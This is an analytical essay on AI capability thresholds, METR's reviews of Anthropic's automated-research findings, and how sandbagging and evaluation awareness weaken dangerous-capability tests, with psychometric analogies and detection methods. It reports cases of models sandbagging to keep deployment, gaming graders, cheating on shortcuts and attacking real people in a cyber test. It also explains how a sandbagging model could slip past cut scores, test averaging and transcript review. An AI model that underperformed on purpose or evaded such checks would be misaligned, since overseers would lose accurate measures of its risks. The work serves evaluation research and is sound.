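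METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. How much the 80% matters depends on how one reads the threshold. In the spring, Anthropic had looked for a doubling attributable to AI. Four-fifths of an acceleration from 1 to 1.9 is a factor of about 1.7, which falls short. The July wording requires only that automation plausibly be a large part of the reason for the acceleration, so the whole 1.9 counts.

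Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still state its conclusions freely and list what was missing. It also warned that much of the redacted material had "multiple plausible interpretations", so full publication might not have resolved the disagreement.

On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic had said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, thought this more likely too high than too low, and then added that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible". From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied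 an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

With an error this large, "more than two" describes the evidence about as well as "less than two" does. Calling 1.97 "less than two" isn't dishonest, but only that wording sounds like a negative finding.

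On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

### Did the earlier measures give warning?

The task suite gave the earliest but least useful signal. Opus 4.6 had passed nearly all of the suite's levels by February, nine months before Anthropic's announcement. A developer who treated that as crossing the threshold would have acted in good time, but passing showed only that one argument for safety no longer held, not how far the model was from the threshold.

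The surveys gave almost no warning, and the fault was in what they asked. The five employees who were worried in February were answering a question about whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher by roughly May, and nothing published since suggests that it could. Anthropic may well be right that they had been thinking of something easier. As late as September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the much stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Progress had nevertheless come close to doubling, by the route that METR, in its review of the February report, had accused Anthropic of neglecting.

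The index did best. It showed a bend in April, seven months before the announcement, and its lowest estimate then, 1.86, was very close to METR's 1.9 in November. Some of that closeness must be luck, because the April figures depended so much on one model. Anthropic's decision not to act on them may also have been right at the time. METR's finding that other factors mattered more in late 2025 fits what Anthropic's staff said about human research in their April interviews. The index couldn't show when the cause had changed from people to AI, because a slope that stays at about 1.9 looks the same either way.

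For that, Anthropic had to rely on people who knew how the research was done, first its own staff and then METR's. By November their conclusion was a forecast. A forecast suits this threshold because Anthropic meant it to take effect early in a feedback loop, before the acceleration became extreme. A company that waits to observe a doubling will always learn of it late. But relying on a forecast also means that no test result decided the matter. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the same assessment and Anthropic's policy and concluded, from what the company had already observed, that it appeared to have crossed the threshold.

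## Why the theory fails when the model responds to the test

Anthropic's research tasks stopped being useful because new models did too well on them. A test can also fail because a capable model does badly on purpose. Every calculation so far has assumed that a model tries equally hard whatever its score will lead to, but a model that has learned what happens above a cut score might try less hard.

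### An error that depends on ability

Suppose a test has a cut score of 0.80 and a model tries only when trying would get it less than 0.80. Otherwise, it sandbags by aiming for 0.72. The model's full-effort score is the average it would get by trying on every occasion. For a model that always tries, this is the same as the true score.

| Full-effort score | Average score on the test | Average error | Decision at 0.80 |
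|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | Clear, correctly |
| 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 | Clear, correctly |
| 0.82 | 0.72 | −0.10 | Clear, wrongly |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | −0.18 | Clear, wrongly |
| 0.98 | 0.72 | −0.26 | Clear, wrongly |

Above the cut, the model's true score is 0.72, but the developer wants to know its full-effort score. Errors measured from the full-effort score don't average zero, and they grow with ability. Both of the theory's conditions therefore fail, but only for the models that the gate is meant to catch.

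Jo and Wilson add terms to X = T + E for systematic effects such as wording, and can still recover ability if the effects of wording average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking. Sandbagging needs a different kind of term:

score = full-effort score + shift(full-effort score) + random error

The shift depends on the ability the developer is trying to measure. Averaging over reworded questions won't remove it as long as the model can still identify what the test is for.

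Suppose the model with a full-effort score of 0.90 takes the test five times and scores 0.71, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.73. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the standard error of the average is about 0.0045 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.73. The cut score is about 18 standard errors above the average. If the developer also tests a mixed group of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.01, the reliability is 0.04 / 0.0401, or 0.998. These figures are excellent, but the decision is wrong because the model's full-effort score is above the cut score. With four times as many items, the interval would be about half as wide but still centred on 0.72.

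If a model had an independent 72% chance of solving each item on a 200-item test, its score would vary by about 0.03 from run to run. A spread of only 0.01 could therefore mean that the model is keeping count of its correct answers, but it could also have an ordinary explanation, that the model reliably solves the same 144 items.

A better clue in the table is that the model at 0.78 outscores the model at 0.98, so a developer might see a new model improve at everything except the dangerous task. Such a drop can have an innocent cause. Anthropic, for example, attributed Claude Mythos 5's lower score on a virology task to shorter answers. A model that aimed for 0.79 would also show almost no drop.

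### Lower cuts and more tests

The earlier remedy for false negatives, an operating cut of 0.72 instead of the cut score of 0.80, would flag this model about half the time because its average score happens to be 0.72. If the model expected that cut, it could aim for 0.60 instead. If the developer then lowered the operating cut to 0.60, an honest model with a true score of 0.65 would be wrongly flagged in 84% of cases, given the earlier standard error of 0.05, and the sandbagging model could aim lower still.

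The margin was meant to cover only random error, which has a typical size, but a model that sandbags controls how large the error is. Keeping the operating cut secret would help against a model that aims to score just below the published one, but Anthropic has printed several of its cut scores in system cards, which later models may well have seen in training.

Averaging over different tests doesn't solve the problem either. If a developer averages six tests, the model might recognise five and score 0.72 on each, but miss the purpose of the sixth and score 0.90. The average is 0.75, so the developer clears the model and loses the one informative result. Using the highest score would have flagged the model, but it would also produce more false positives among honest models.

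Requiring only one flag out of six also loses most of its power. When errors were independent, this rule missed a capable model about once in 16,000 cases. If the model recognises each test 90% of the time, a recognised test always misses it, and an unrecognised test misses it 20% of the time as before, all six will miss it 61% of the time (0.92^6). This still assumes that the model recognises each test independently. If it recognises all six, all six will miss it, and their agreement will look like convergent evidence.

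### Recognising a test is not hiding ability

A learner driver who sees the examiner's clipboard knows she is being tested. If she then checks her mirrors more often than usual, she is behaving differently, but the examiner still sees her best driving. She is hiding her ability if she stalls on purpose because she doesn't want to pass and have to drive her brother to school every morning.

In AI models, recognising a test is called evaluation awareness and hiding ability is called sandbagging. Evidence of one isn't evidence of the other. A model may remark that a task looks artificial and still do it as well as it can. It may also become more cautious and refuse more requests, which doesn't hide its ability, because a developer can see the refusals and partly correct for them, as OpenAI did with Astra. A model can also underperform without recognising a test, if training has taught it to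 do badly on a certain kind of question wherever it appears.

A capability threshold works worst when a model hides ability selectively, near the cutoff. A constant error would be easier to handle, because a developer who learned its size could subtract it. We can't determine from theory how often current models do any of these things.

### What people can do and what they usually do

Psychologists recognised long ago that scores depend on effort as well as ability. Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of maximum performance, which show how well people can do, from tests of typical performance, which show what they ordinarily do. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) traces how Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied this distinction to work in 1988. Sackett and his colleagues compared supermarket cashiers' speed in short timed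 observations with their speed on ordinary shifts. The fastest cashiers under observation were often not the fastest on a normal day. Across many later studies of different jobs, maximum and typical performance correlate at about 0.42.

A test of dangerous capability is supposed to measure maximum performance. Sackett and his colleagues gave three conditions for measuring it: people know someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the test is short enough for them to stay focused. Under these conditions everyone should try hard, so differences in scores should mostly reflect ability.

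The evidence for this is fairly good but modest in scale. In Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart*, 138 students spent an hour and a half looking up computer hardware prices on two shops' websites, a task so tedious that eight others quit. Under maximum-performance conditions, the students put in more effort, and their results depended less on differences in the amount and direction of that effort and more on knowledge and skill. When Klehe and Latham had 167 business students rate each other's teamwork, only ability predicted maximum performance, whereas typical performance also depended on motivation. Sackett himself later judged that few studies had compared the two kinds of performance without some other difference confounding the comparison.

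Testers can announce an evaluation and keep it short, but they can't make anyone accept the instruction to do their best. *Understanding and Assessing Cultural Intelligence* checks its own test against the three conditions and concedes that there was "no guarantee" that people had done their best. Item response models have the same problem when they estimate ability from right and wrong answers alone. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* makes the unstated condition explicit: respondents must comply with the instruction to show their maximum performance.

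It is reasonable to assume that a cashier who knows about the evaluation will work harder, because slacking in front of the boss invites trouble. But if a high score would bring restrictions or retraining, knowing about the evaluation could lower a model's score, so Sackett's first condition would work against the second.

### Job applicants and feigned memory loss

Some people shift their scores on purpose. Job applicants can usually guess which answers an employer wants on a personality questionnaire. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Birkeland and colleagues found that applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher than non-applicants on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.11 higher on extraversion. A shift of 0.45 takes someone from the middle of the non-applicant group to about the 67th percentile.

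Employers have tried several remedies:

- Some questionnaires include a scale that catches implausible virtue, such as never having been late. Correcting the other scores with it does little to improve predictions of job performance, partly because some people really are that punctual.
- Warning applicants that the test can detect faking lowers scores by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which leaves some of the inflation in place.
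- Forced-choice questions make applicants choose between statements that sound equally flattering. Cao and Drasgow's 2019 meta-analysis put the remaining inflation at only about 0.06 standard deviations.

The forced-choice result is impressive but hard to transfer to capability tests. The forced-choice format works by hiding which answer will please the employer. On a virology question, a model that knows the right answer also knows which answers are wrong, and can lower its score by choosing any of them.

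Feigned impairment is a closer match, because people gain by appearing less able than they are. Suppose someone seeking compensation for an accident claims to have lost their memory. A psychologist shows them 50 pictures, then 50 pairs of one old and one new picture, and asks which picture in each pair they saw before. A person with no memory at all would guess and get about 25 right. The chance of getting 15 or fewer by guessing is about 0.003. Somebody who scores 15 has almost certainly recognised many of the old pictures and avoided them, so the low score is evidence of memory.

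This reasoning only catches people who miss too many pictures on purpose. At the usual 5% level, a score has to be 18 or lower to count as worse than guessing. Someone who remembers everything and deliberately misses 20 pictures still gets 30. The sandbagging model that scored 0.72 would not be caught on a two-choice test, where guessing gives 50%, and would be even further above chance on a four-choice test, where guessing gives 25%. On an open-ended task such as attacking a browser, guessing almost never succeeds, so no score can be below chance.

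Psychologists therefore also use memory tests that look hard but are so easy that most people with real memory problems do well. On the Test of Memory Malingering, which has 50 pictures, fewer than 45 correct on the second trial is a warning sign of feigning. Sollman and Berry's 2011 meta-analysis of tests of effort found that feigners scored about 1.5 standard deviations below honest examinees on average. The tests correctly flagged roughly 69% of feigners and wrongly flagged about 10% of honest people. At those rates, if one examinee in ten is feigning, only 43% of the people flagged are feigners, as are just under 4% of those who pass.

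To detect sandbagging, a developer could add items that much weaker models solve nearly every time. If a capable model failed them, the failure would need an explanation. But a careful sandbagger would solve the easy items and fail the hard ones, as a weaker model does. Its answers would then fit an item response theory model, which would underestimate its ability.

Many of the studies behind these error rates also used volunteers asked to feign, since real feigners seldom admit it. Validating a detection method on models told to sandbag has the same problem, because a model that sandbags unprompted may do it differently.

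### When the developer responds too

People, as well as models, can respond to a test. Donald Campbell, who devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix with Fiske, argued in the 1970s that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts what it was meant to monitor. This became known as Campbell's law, and much of the evidence for it comes from schools.

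Daniel Koretz, a researcher on educational testing, uses a vocabulary test to explain the problem (Education Week, 2008). A typical high school student knows about 11,000 root words, and a test may sample 40 of them. If a teacher drills the class on those 40 words for weeks, every pupil can get full marks, though the drill has covered less than half of one percent of that vocabulary. Contamination can raise an AI model's benchmark score in the same way, because the model has trained on the test questions.

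Researchers can check whether high scores carry over to other tests by giving a second test that nobody prepared for. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district that had switched commercial tests after 1986. In 1990 they gave the old test to about 750 third-graders who had just taken the new one. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th national percentile on the new test and the 51st on the old one, a difference of seven months of schooling. In reading the gap was much smaller, 42nd against 38th.

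Low effort probably does not explain the lower scores, although the pupils had no reason to try hard for the researchers. Koretz and colleagues gave another group a fresh version of the current test, also with nothing at stake, and the median mathematics result was at the 78th percentile on both versions. Comparing two equivalent versions is the standard way to estimate reliability, but it did not reveal the inflation because the pupils were prepared for any test of that design.

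Statewide gains followed a similar pattern. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a low-stakes federal test, according to Education Week (2008). *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that fourth-grade reading in Texas improved by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test over four years, depending on ethnic group, but by 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. Some of the progress in Texas was real, since fourth-graders' NAEP scores in mathematics rose more than the national average did.

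Critics had two reasonable objections. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* points out that pupils should improve more on a test that matches their state's curriculum than on a general one. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that the evidence for inflation is thin and leans on the 1991 study, whose district and tests remain anonymous. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) has since used much more data, from hundreds of state trends between 2009 and 2024, to estimate that state tests overstate progress on NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. The gap between the tests is well established, but it isn't clear how much of it is inflation. The first objection still stands, because the paper lists differences in content as a possible cause alongside teaching to the test and cheating.

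A school always wants higher scores, but what an AI developer wants depends on the test. It wants a high score on the coding benchmark in its launch announcement, so it has every reason to train on similar tasks, build a good scaffold and report the best of several attempts. It is better off with a low score on a test of cyberattacks, and it can lower that score without cheating by doing less. For example, staff may stop improving the scaffold once the model has failed, or follow up only the worrying answers in a survey, as Anthropic did in February.

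Coaching can also lower a score. If a developer trained a model to forget the 40 words on the test, its score would collapse even though it still knew the rest of the vocabulary. Contamination instead raises danger scores, which makes a false negative less likely. It therefore mattered for the claim that Astra was Critical but would matter much less for a claim that a model is safe.

Koretz's remedy, an independent test, should work for checking low scores as well as high ones. OpenAI's fresh set of 20 browser flaws was a small version of it, and the high score held up. To check a low score, a developer would need outsiders to write a test that its staff had never seen or trained against. Even that would only address the developer's influence, because the model could recognise the new test as easily as the old one.

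### What testers can do to models but not to people

A developer can return a model to its state before a test, or copy it and tell half the copies that a high score will lead to restrictions and the other half that it will lead to release. A psychologist can't do either with a person. If 200 copies that expect restrictions average 0.72 and 200 that expect release average 0.90, the gap is more than four standard errors, assuming each copy does one independent task. Copies also don't remember earlier tests, so a model can't become more careful after a tester has caught it, unless the results are included in later training. A gap of zero would be less informative, because the model might recognise both versions as tests and ignore the stated consequences.

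Developers can also retrain a model on correct answers and see whether its score jumps. A large jump after very little training suggests that the model already had the ability, particularly if the same training does nothing for an older, weaker model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work where people can supply the answers, as with known software flaws. They argue that it fails for abilities that humans lack, such as finding a kind of flaw nobody has thought of, because there are no answers to train on. This objection is weak for thresholds about novices and known weapons, since experts know the answers, but serious for thresholds about novel weapons or unprecedented attacks. Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test, although they can't yet read those signs perfectly.

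Testing more copies of a model may not average out the error, because copies that see the same cues may all settle on the same score without communicating. If 200 job applicants have the chance to fake a questionnaire, some won't and the rest will do it to different degrees, so the employer still learns something from the spread of scores. Asking one copy of a model to judge whether another is holding back may not help either, because the judge could follow the same strategy.

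But testers who catch one copy learn something about all the others, which isn't true of job applicants. Suppose the model slips and shows its full ability in 1% of runs. The average over 300 runs would barely move, but at least one run would probably contain a slip, just as an attacker with 300 attempts would probably succeed at least once. A tester would therefore learn more from reading the best transcripts than from averaging the scores. If the model never slips under the conditions tested, more runs under those conditions won't reveal its full ability.

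## Testing for evaluation awareness and sandbagging

Researchers have often measured whether models recognise tests, less often whether recognising a test changes their behaviour, and least often whether they score lower on purpose. Most of the studies concern alignment evaluations, which test a model's conduct, such as whether it lies or ignores a restriction to help it finish a task. Gates depend mainly on capability tests, so these results are only indirect evidence about gates.

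### How often models recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests many frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, conclude that many properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

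The 96% is hard to interpret unless we also know how often the model suspects a test in real conversations. If that rate is 5%, the model can tell tests from real use well, but if it is also 96%, the model can't tell them apart at all.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) give rates for real use, though for other models and for the broader category of metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone grades or oversees a task. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

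They also followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The share of samples in which the model wrote that its alignment might be being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment evaluations and stayed at zero on capability tests. The zero is reassuring for capability thresholds, but those tests were hard engineering problems, which give a model less reason to suspect a test than questions about viruses do. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

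These figures count only what the models wrote. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internals and found signs that it recognised a test in about 29% of the main behavioural tests, although its written reasoning didn't mention this. A model that mentions being tested less often may therefore still suspect it just as often. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 raised the possibility of a test less often than Opus 4.5 but was better at recognising one when asked.

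OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, addresses the problem and sets out the strengths and limits of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which is also about conduct, summarises the company's position that newer models can often tell when someone is testing them and may then give the answers that evaluators expect.

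### What models do differently

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. Each task was long and included a warning, restriction or obstacle that the model had to respond to. All six models did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing.

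Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective and naming a wrong one both changed the success rate substantially, but in opposite directions. What a model thinks the test is for seems to matter more than whether it knows it is being tested.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The drop for Fable 5.2 seems to contradict the previous study, but the line mentions behaviour and so also hints at the objective, which means the two studies may agree.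 The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of being tested affects a model's choices. A judge model scored transcripts from automated behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, using evidence from Mythos's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence connected this awareness to a concrete choice or action. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. Readers therefore don't know whether to expect the model to behave better or worse outside the audits, or by how much.

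Capability tests provide at least one example of evaluation awareness without sandbagging. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports simulated reruns of the situation, in which the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Believing that nothing is real could raise a score on a cyber test by giving the model less reason to refuse.

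### Evidence of deliberate underperformance

The clearest measurements of sandbagging come from a question-and-answer test in which o3 learns that a score above a certain level will block its deployment. o3 sandbagged in 1.7% of samples late in reinforcement learning, and in 10.8% in the released version, after safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran a version in which a score *below* the level would block deployment. Reasoning about evaluation increased over training only when a high score would block deployment, which gave the model a reason to score low. So the zero for engineering problems may not hold for a test whose result has consequences for the model.

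A sandbagging rate of 10.8% could matter near a cut score. If o3 averaged 0.90 when it tried and scored zero when it sandbagged, its overall average would be about 0.80. But unlike ordinary capability tests, this one included a statement of what would happen to a model that did well, and o3 still did not sandbag in nearly 90% of samples.

Two other reports are harder to weigh because they are second-hand. A review on the forum LessWrong, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, describes tests of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. The model voiced awareness of being tested more often than any other Apollo had seen, named Apollo and METR in its reasoning, and sandbagged to preserve its deployment. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites a finding that models adjust their performance to the apparent purpose of a test, showing less ability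 when it seems to be about safety. The post it links to concerns Astra's work on safety research. If the finding holds up, it is more relevant to gates than findings about conduct are, although safety research is not a dangerous capability.

In an account published with Astra's system card, OpenAI reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI stresses that its findings on evasion, including Astra's undetected underperformance, come largely from instructing the model to evade, so they don't show that it does so unprompted.

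The evidence against widespread sandbagging is fairly good, but some of it is getting old. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of AISI's report, models could sandbag when prompted, but there was no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously.

Models also often go too far to get a high score. AISI recounts that in one cyber test, which an error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the test infrastructure. Mythos Preview trained on a grader's test data to improve its forecasting score. Models that break the rules to score higher on tests of cyberattacks and AI research are unlikely to be holding back on the same tests. The results that have troubled developers most, including Astra's attacks on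 a hardened browser, have been high scores on the tests that a sandbagging model would be expected to fail.

None of this rules out a model that sandbags rarely, or only on the one test that would trigger safeguards. Evaluators can look for such a model in several ways, and the easiest is to read what it wrote.

### Reading transcripts

A transcript may show that a model failed on purpose, either because its reasoning states the intention or because its answer contradicts its working. To check Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. They came from two partly trained versions of the model, the final version, and a version trained to be helpful without refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. A researcher then reviewed every transcript that scored above zero for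 sandbagging or at least 3 out of 10 for other concerning behavior. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging. It also investigated large drops in score between earlier and later versions and found no cause for concern.

If a grader that never misses a case finds no sandbagging in a sample of 1,000 transcripts, the rule of three limits the sandbagging rate to about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The limit rises to 0.6% if the grader catches half of cases, and to 3% if it catches one in ten. If the model never gives any sign that it is sandbagging, the sample sets no limit. Anthropic acknowledged that subtle, unvoiced sandbagging "could easily go undetected".

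A random sample is also poor at finding sandbagging on one important test. Suppose that test supplies 1% of the transcripts in a sample of 1,000, and the model sandbags half the time on it. The sample will contain about five sandbagged transcripts. A grader that catches 20% of sandbagged transcripts would miss all five about a third of the time (0.8^5). Reading every transcript from the tests that decide the gate would help more than enlarging the sample.

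False alarms matter less here, because a person can check each flagged transcript, which mostly just takes time. To estimate how many cases a detector misses, the evaluator needs known cases to test it on. AISI tested its automated monitor for cheating in transcripts on examples that people had already identified, and presented its counts as lower bounds. Evaluators could do the same for sandbagging if they had known examples.

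This check gets weaker as models need to write out less of their reasoning. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and inferred that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But the range of such tasks is growing. 凤凰网科技 reports that Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems any earlier model solved this way. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

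### Comparing realistic and artificial tests

If a model scores lower only when it suspects a test, its score should rise when the same task looks like ordinary work. The evaluator compares its scores on two equally difficult versions of the task, one with the usual signs of a test and one without. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey presented at the 2026 ICML conference, lists three main remedies: making tests resemble real use, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and directly suppressing evaluation awareness.

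The evaluator can set the false alarm rate, conventionally at 5%, but the detection rate then depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model solves 90% of tasks in the realistic version and 80% in the artificial one. With 20 independent attempts at each version, the evaluator would detect the difference only about 14% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 200 attempts at each version, which is practical for short questions but hardly for attacks that take a day.

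The 5% covers only false alarms due to chance. If the realistic version is easier or gives clearer instructions, the scores will differ even if the model tries equally hard on both. Hsu and Arnesen's six models did worse in evaluations, apparently in part because they misunderstood what the evaluators wanted. An evaluator who saw the same gap on a capability test might mistake it for sandbagging.

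The comparison would fail if the model recognised both versions as tests, or assumed that anyone asking about dangerous subjects may be testing it. Small inconsistencies in the data or in tool responses can reveal that an environment is simulated. Realism is also hardest to achieve where it matters most for a gate, since a developer can't let a model attack a real bank to see how well it does. It may be easier to compare the model's performance on a test of a dangerous capability with its performance on harmless work that requires similar skills, such as fixing software flaws for a customer.

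### Training the model to show its ability

A large jump in score after a little training on correct answers suggests hidden ability, but models that aren't sandbagging also improve, because they learn the format of the task and may pick up real skills. The evaluator therefore gives the same training to models with no reason to sandbag, and treats a gain as a warning only if it is unusually large compared with theirs.

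Suppose honest models gain 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A warning level of 8.9 points then gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Ability that the model was hiding | Share that the training recovers | Average gain | Chance of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 points | 5% |
| 3 points | All | 7 points | 26% |
| 10 points | Half | 9 points | 51% |
| 10 points | All | 14 points | 95% |

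In this invented example, the detection rate depends on both how much ability the model was hiding and how much of it the training recovers. The check is weak when training brings out the ability only on questions like those in the training set. The warning level may also be too high if the honest models used to set it are older and weaker, because they may have more to learn and so gain more from the training than a capable model that was trying all along.

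The higher score after training is useful even if the evaluator can't tell whether the model was sandbagging. A developer who wants to know what an attacker could get the model to do can compare that score with the threshold without knowing why the first score was low. This makes detecting sandbagging somewhat less important, though the developer may mistake a newly taught skill for one the model already had.

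Training a model not to refuse is a different intervention. It stops the model from openly declining dangerous questions, but the model can still give wrong answers on purpose.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers looking for internal signs that a model has recognised a test usually start with examples where they know whether the signs should be present, then look for the same signs during an evaluation. Anthropic found the unvoiced awareness in Mythos Preview this way.

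Most published figures are for awareness, which is a poor proxy for sandbagging. If 43% of a model's transcripts show that awareness affected some choice, a detector that flagged all of them would be useless for finding the few in which the model lowered its score. The detector's false positive rate is also hard to establish, because a researcher can confirm that a text describes a test but has no independent way to find out whether the model took it for one.

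Altering the model's internal activity gives more direct evidence of sandbagging. If researchers suppress the patterns associated with recognising a test and the model's score rises, something connected with recognition was probably lowering it. Clumsy interference usually damages performance, so it is unlikely to explain a rise. An unchanged score is ambiguous, because the interference may have removed both the sandbagging and some of the model's ability.

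So far Anthropic has mostly reported how suppressing evaluation awareness affects behaviour. In Opus 4.6, it modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. It also worsened some measures of alignment in Mythos Preview. Both models may have behaved better because they suspected a test. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is genuine may help a model spot misuse, in which case suppressing that thought would also make it more gullible with real users.

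These methods would fail if a model represented its awareness in a form the tools don't detect. They also require full access to the model, which outside evaluators often lack.

### Improbable patterns of answers

Item response theory offers a check that needs only the model's answers. Suppose a model of ability 0 takes an easy item with difficulty −2 and a hard item with difficulty 2, both with discrimination 1. It will solve the easy item and fail the hard one 78% of the time, and do the reverse only 1.4% of the time, although both patterns give the same total score. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a pattern of answers is for a test-taker of the estimated ability, and exam boards use it to find candidates who may have cheated or answered carelessly.

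Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 items from HarmBench. They told models that they were being evaluated and should behave as cautiously as possible, either on every item, only in their weakest category of harm, or only when a certain phrase appeared. They set the detection threshold so that it would flag 10% of 171 models given no such instruction.

| Where the model changed its behaviour | Flagged by person-fit | Typical shift in estimated ability |
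|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 28 of 31 runs (90%) | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| When a phrase appeared | 29 of 30 runs (97%) | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Throughout | 11 of 31 runs (35%) | 1.69 |

The check works best on the smallest shifts, because a model that changes its behaviour on only some items leaves an odd pattern in its results, while one that changes throughout looks like an ordinary model of a different ability. To catch models that change throughout, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared each model's result on 40 items with an earlier estimate of its ability. This comparison flagged 84% of them. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of runs of every kind.

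A developer testing a new model can't count on the combined rate, because it has no earlier estimate to use as a baseline. It could use a partly trained version of the model, as Anthropic did when it looked for drops in Opus 4.6's scores, but ability changes during training for many legitimate reasons. Without a baseline, the relevant figure for uniform sandbagging is 35%.

These models were also too careful on a test of refusals, which made them look safer. Nobody asked them to hide knowledge, so a capability test might produce different patterns. Person-fit analysis also needs many items whose difficulty is known from many other models, so it is of little use for two long virology tasks. It would also miss a careful sandbagger that failed only the hard items.

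### Why detection rates may not carry over

Researchers need models they know are sandbagging to measure a detection rate, so they usually instruct or train models to sandbag. In December 2025, AISI evaluated ten detection methods through an auditing game, in which one team typically prepares models that hide something and another tries to identify them. Such games show whether a method can work, but the detection rate depends on how the first team made its models sandbag.

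In tests by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the person-fit results varied widely with the wording of the instructions. When the models were cautious throughout, the check flagged 18% of runs with plain wording, 20% when the instruction gave the model a persona and 70% when it offered an incentive. These figures are rough because each rests on 10 or 11 runs, but a rate that varies nearly fourfold with wording alone is a poor basis for predicting what a model would do with no instruction.

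An instruction to sandbag may leave traces that spontaneous sandbagging would not, because the model may discuss the instruction in its reasoning or follow it clumsily. Testing on models trained to sandbag has a similar limitation, since a detection method may learn to recognize the effects of that particular training. Naturally occurring cases would not solve the problem, because researchers can collect only the ones they noticed, which are probably the easiest to detect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their models might be easier to catch than ones that vary their responses more strategically.

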